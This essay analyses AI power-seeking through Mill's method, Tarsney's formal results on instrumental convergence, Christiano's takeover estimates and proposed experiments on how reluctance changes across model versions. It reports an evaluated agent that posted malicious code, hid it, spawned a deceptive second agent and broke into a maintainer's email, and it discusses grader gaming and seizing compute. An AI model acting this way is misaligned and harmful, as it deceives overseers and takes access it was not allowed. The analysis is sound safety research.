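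The school's members corrected their conclusions in practice with what Mill calls "innumerable allowances", but he denies that allowances were what the theory needed. When a theory leaves out causes as important as the one it includes, later corrections will probably be too small, because the theorists have attended only to the cause they started with.

That seems to undermine Mill's own economics, which also starts from one desire. His defence has to be that economics deals only with parts of life where wealth is the main aim. Anyone who applies his method to power-seeking AI therefore has to ask whether, in some situations, one cause outweighs the others to the same degree.

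### Why most goals favour power

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would want some of the same things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the idea, now called instrumental convergence. An agent that wants to fetch coffee, cure malaria or make paperclips can't do it once it's switched off, so it has a reason to keep itself running. It also has reasons to gather resources and information, and to stop people from changing its goals, since it would probably do less towards its current goals if they were changed.

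Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states this mathematically. The agent faces a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. Each plan available to it at a position t gives a lottery over the outcomes, and L(t) is the set of these lotteries. On the simplest definition of power, t gives more power than another position s if L(t) contains every lottery in L(s) and at least one more.

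Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random to represent an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals. The draw favours no outcome over any other and rules out no pattern of utilities, except that the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent to everything. Tarsney also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is sure that its utilities will never change. Tarsney assumes expected utility maximisation because it is standard in the field, and is sceptical of the argument that exploitation would force advanced agents to conform to it.

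The agent might, for example, be choosing between two greenhouses and care only about which crop it grows. In the first it can grow tomatoes or roses, and in the second it can also grow lettuce. There is a one-in-three chance that it likes lettuce best, in which case it chooses the second greenhouse. Otherwise both are equally good and it picks at random, so overall it has a two-in-three chance of choosing the second. Tarsney proves that extra options of this sort always make a random agent more likely than not to choose the position that offers them, though not certain to.

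A stronger result holds when one set of lotteries surrounds the other. Suppose poor tools give the agent a 60 percent chance of whichever crop it tries to grow and a 20 percent chance of each of the other two. With better tools, the figures are 80, 10 and 10. Any agent that isn't indifferent between the crops will then prefer the better tools and give something up to get them. If it values the crops at 1, 0.5 and 0, the poor tools are worth 0.7 to it and the better ones 0.85. It would accept a risk of almost 18 percent of getting its worst crop instead of the better tools.

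These results support several of Omohundro's claims. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could usually have had the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing. Free information never shrinks the set of lotteries, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Money and computing power come close to the better tools, because they help with nearly any goal.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that under some definitions of power, the claim that power is valuable is trivially true and therefore uninteresting. Macaulay made a similar complaint about self-interest. Tarsney concedes that the proofs are elementary, but replies that they also show that agents will make sacrifices and take risks to gain power. This is a fair answer. Tarsney's definition also doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so an observer could in principle work out which of two positions gives more power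 before seeing the agent choose.

However, real positions rarely contain everything their alternatives offer. Tarsney extends the results to some positions that lead to different outcomes, then proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. An example with a greenhouse and four possible crops shows why. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one crop, leaving each of the others with a one-in-three chance. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one crop to a half, leaving each of the others with a one-in-six chance. An agent that is happy with anything except lettuce does better in the first position, where it is certain to be satisfied, than in the second, where its chance is five in six. An agent that wants only roses does better in the second, where its chance is one in two instead of one in three.

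Which position gives an agent more power depends on what the agent wants, much as Macaulay said of France and England. A forecaster who knows nothing about the agent's goals can't make a prediction in such cases. Tarsney expects us to learn little from the results about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from having absolute power, and seeking more power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life.

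The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goals, and nearly absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that the argument predicts more about future agents if they have a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power.

### The corrected prediction

Absolute power may be very attractive, but whether an agent tries to get it also depends on the chance of success and on what the agent would have otherwise. Measure every outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. Let p be the agent's estimate of its chance of success, G the value of succeeding, F the value of failing and S the value of not trying. C is whatever the attempt costs, including any dislike of the act itself. The agent tries if:

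pG + (1 − p)F − C > S

If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and the attempt itself carries no penalty, the agent tries whenever p is greater than S. A booking assistant that can already make 99 percent of its bookings will try only if its chance of success is above 99 percent. An agent that wants to cure a disease, and has a 5 percent chance of doing so with its current computers, will try at any chance above 5 percent. The 'cure' agent is therefore much more likely to try to seize a data centre, even though its goal is more admirable.

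We can now add the allowances from earlier sections. An agent with limited computation may not notice an opportunity, which makes attempts rarer, but this correction should shrink as systems become more capable. Mistaken beliefs also affect the prediction because the agent acts on its own estimate of p, so an overconfident agent will make attempts that a better-informed one would not.

If the agent can't rank its options, S becomes a range, say from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on which of several utility functions the agent acts on. With the values of success and failure as before, the forecaster can predict an attempt when p is 0.7 and no attempt when p is 0.2, but can't predict either when p is 0.5. Habits such as favouring the first option matter mostly near the threshold.

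Training is the hardest factor to allow for, because it can change both S and C, and in either direction. Developers can train an agent to be content with modest results or to dislike taking access without permission. They can also reward it for finishing tasks by any means. Tarsney suggests that an observer who knows nothing about an agent should think it no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. That is reasonable for such an observer, but the people who forecast AI behaviour know a good deal about how developers train models, and they should use that knowledge.

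The corrected prediction is therefore that an agent that notices a way to gain more control over outcomes will take it if, under every utility function it might act on, it estimates that the gain outweighs the drawbacks and any reluctance it learned in training. When an option gives the agent more of one kind of power and less of another, nobody can predict its choice without knowing what it wants.

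This is much weaker than saying that advanced AI will seek power. For a system nobody has built, a forecaster can say that greater capability will probably raise p and make opportunities easier to notice, but not how large S or C will be. Mill's complaint about his father's school applies here, since training's effect on S and C may matter as much as the general usefulness of power.

The complaint is much weaker when success is nearly certain and nearly total. If p is 0.99, an agent will hold back only if S and C add up to more than 0.99. One cause then outweighs the others for most possible agents, as the desire for wealth does in Mill's markets, although an agent with a very strong aversion would still hold back.

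A prediction this uncertain can still justify precautions. Mill did not think rulers were wholly selfish, but he granted that his father's school was right to want constitutional checks, because such checks exist mainly to restrain rulers' selfish interests. Tarsney notes that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent has power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about.

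### Christiano's warning

Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, in a series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He puts the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A few days later, he told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that his estimate for the next year alone was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

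*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) bases this warning on what training rewards, and none of the press accounts relies on money pumps or axioms. Christiano helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He and Hinton now call it a temporary measure, because it teaches a model to get high scores rather than to help people, and models are learning to game the grading.

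Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it hid what it had done. It also created a second agent that posed as a user and argued for the request, and it broke into a maintainer's email.

This is good evidence that an agent may deceive people who could keep it from getting a result. It is weaker evidence that the agent was seeking lasting control, since everything it did served its assigned challenge. Christiano's coin-flip estimate is his own judgement, and no theorem or experiment yields it. Waiting won't test it very well either, because three years without a takeover would be only about twice as likely under a 1 percent forecast as under a 50 percent forecast.

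Christiano's argument includes evidence about the goals that training produces, which Omohundro's lacks. It still relies on some of Omohundro's reasoning to connect high scores to a takeover. An agent that wants high scores can get them by doing good work or by fooling the grader, and if it controlled the computers that record the scores, it could give itself any score it liked. The agent would only have to want the score steadily enough to carry out a long plan, and it could do that without satisfying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in all its choices.

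The two arguments make different predictions about today's models. A researcher could offer an agent extra access while varying whether the access helps with its task and whether the agent believes the result will be graded. An agent with lasting goals of its own should take useful access whether or not it expects a grade, while one that wants only the grade should lose interest in the access when it expects none. An agent that takes even useless access probably has a habit from training or likes access for its own sake. In tests on o3, later snapshots responded more to beliefs about the grader. This supports Christiano's side, but the tests measured coding style and honesty, not attempts to gain control.

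### From present models to later ones

Suppose a researcher tests successive versions of a model on simulated office work. Each version expects to finish half its tasks with the access it has. It can also try to take administrator rights without permission. If it succeeds, it is certain to finish the task, and if it fails, the task ends. An agent that cared only about finishing would try whenever its chance of success was above 50 percent. The researcher varies that chance and finds that the first four versions start trying at 95, 90, 85 and 80 percent respectively. In the formula, their reluctance has fallen from 0.45 to 0.30.

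Extending a straight line through these results gives 75 percent for the fifth version. If she registers this prediction before the fifth version exists and it is correct, that is better evidence than the line's close fit to the first four. Repeated correct predictions for models from several developers would be better still.

She would also need to know why the reluctance is falling before she could tell how far the line extends. The line reaches 50 percent at the tenth version, which would have no reluctance left. After that, it implies that models will try at worse than even odds, as if access were a reward in itself. The trend may level off well before then. Perhaps developers have been steadily increasing the share of training that rewards only finished tasks. She could train small models with different shares and see whether the threshold moves as the line implies. This is Mill's remedy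 of studying a cause separately, and it would let her predict the next version from its developer's plans.

The extrapolation would be unsafe if the developer changed its training method between versions, because the cause of the earlier trend might no longer operate. It would also be unsafe if the thresholds varied erratically from one version to the next, because there would be no trend to extend. A steady trend in one quantity is also weak evidence about another. For example, the finding that larger models choose more consistently between short descriptions is no evidence of how reluctant they will be to take power.

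Test recognition would also block the inference, unless researchers can measure it. If each new version recognises more tests, a rising threshold might mean only that models are behaving better for evaluators. She would need some tests that the models can't distinguish from ordinary work, or a reliable way to find out which tests they recognised. If the thresholds in recognised and unrecognised tests agree over several versions, she can be more confident in the trend.

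Christiano does not expect present remedies to work indefinitely. According to Patel, he thinks better graders and fixes for reward gaming will help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

Extrapolation is least reliable where Tarsney's results are most predictive, which is when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power. No existing model has had such a chance, and nobody could safely offer it one. A researcher can describe one in a simulation, but a system capable of using it could probably also detect that the offer was false.
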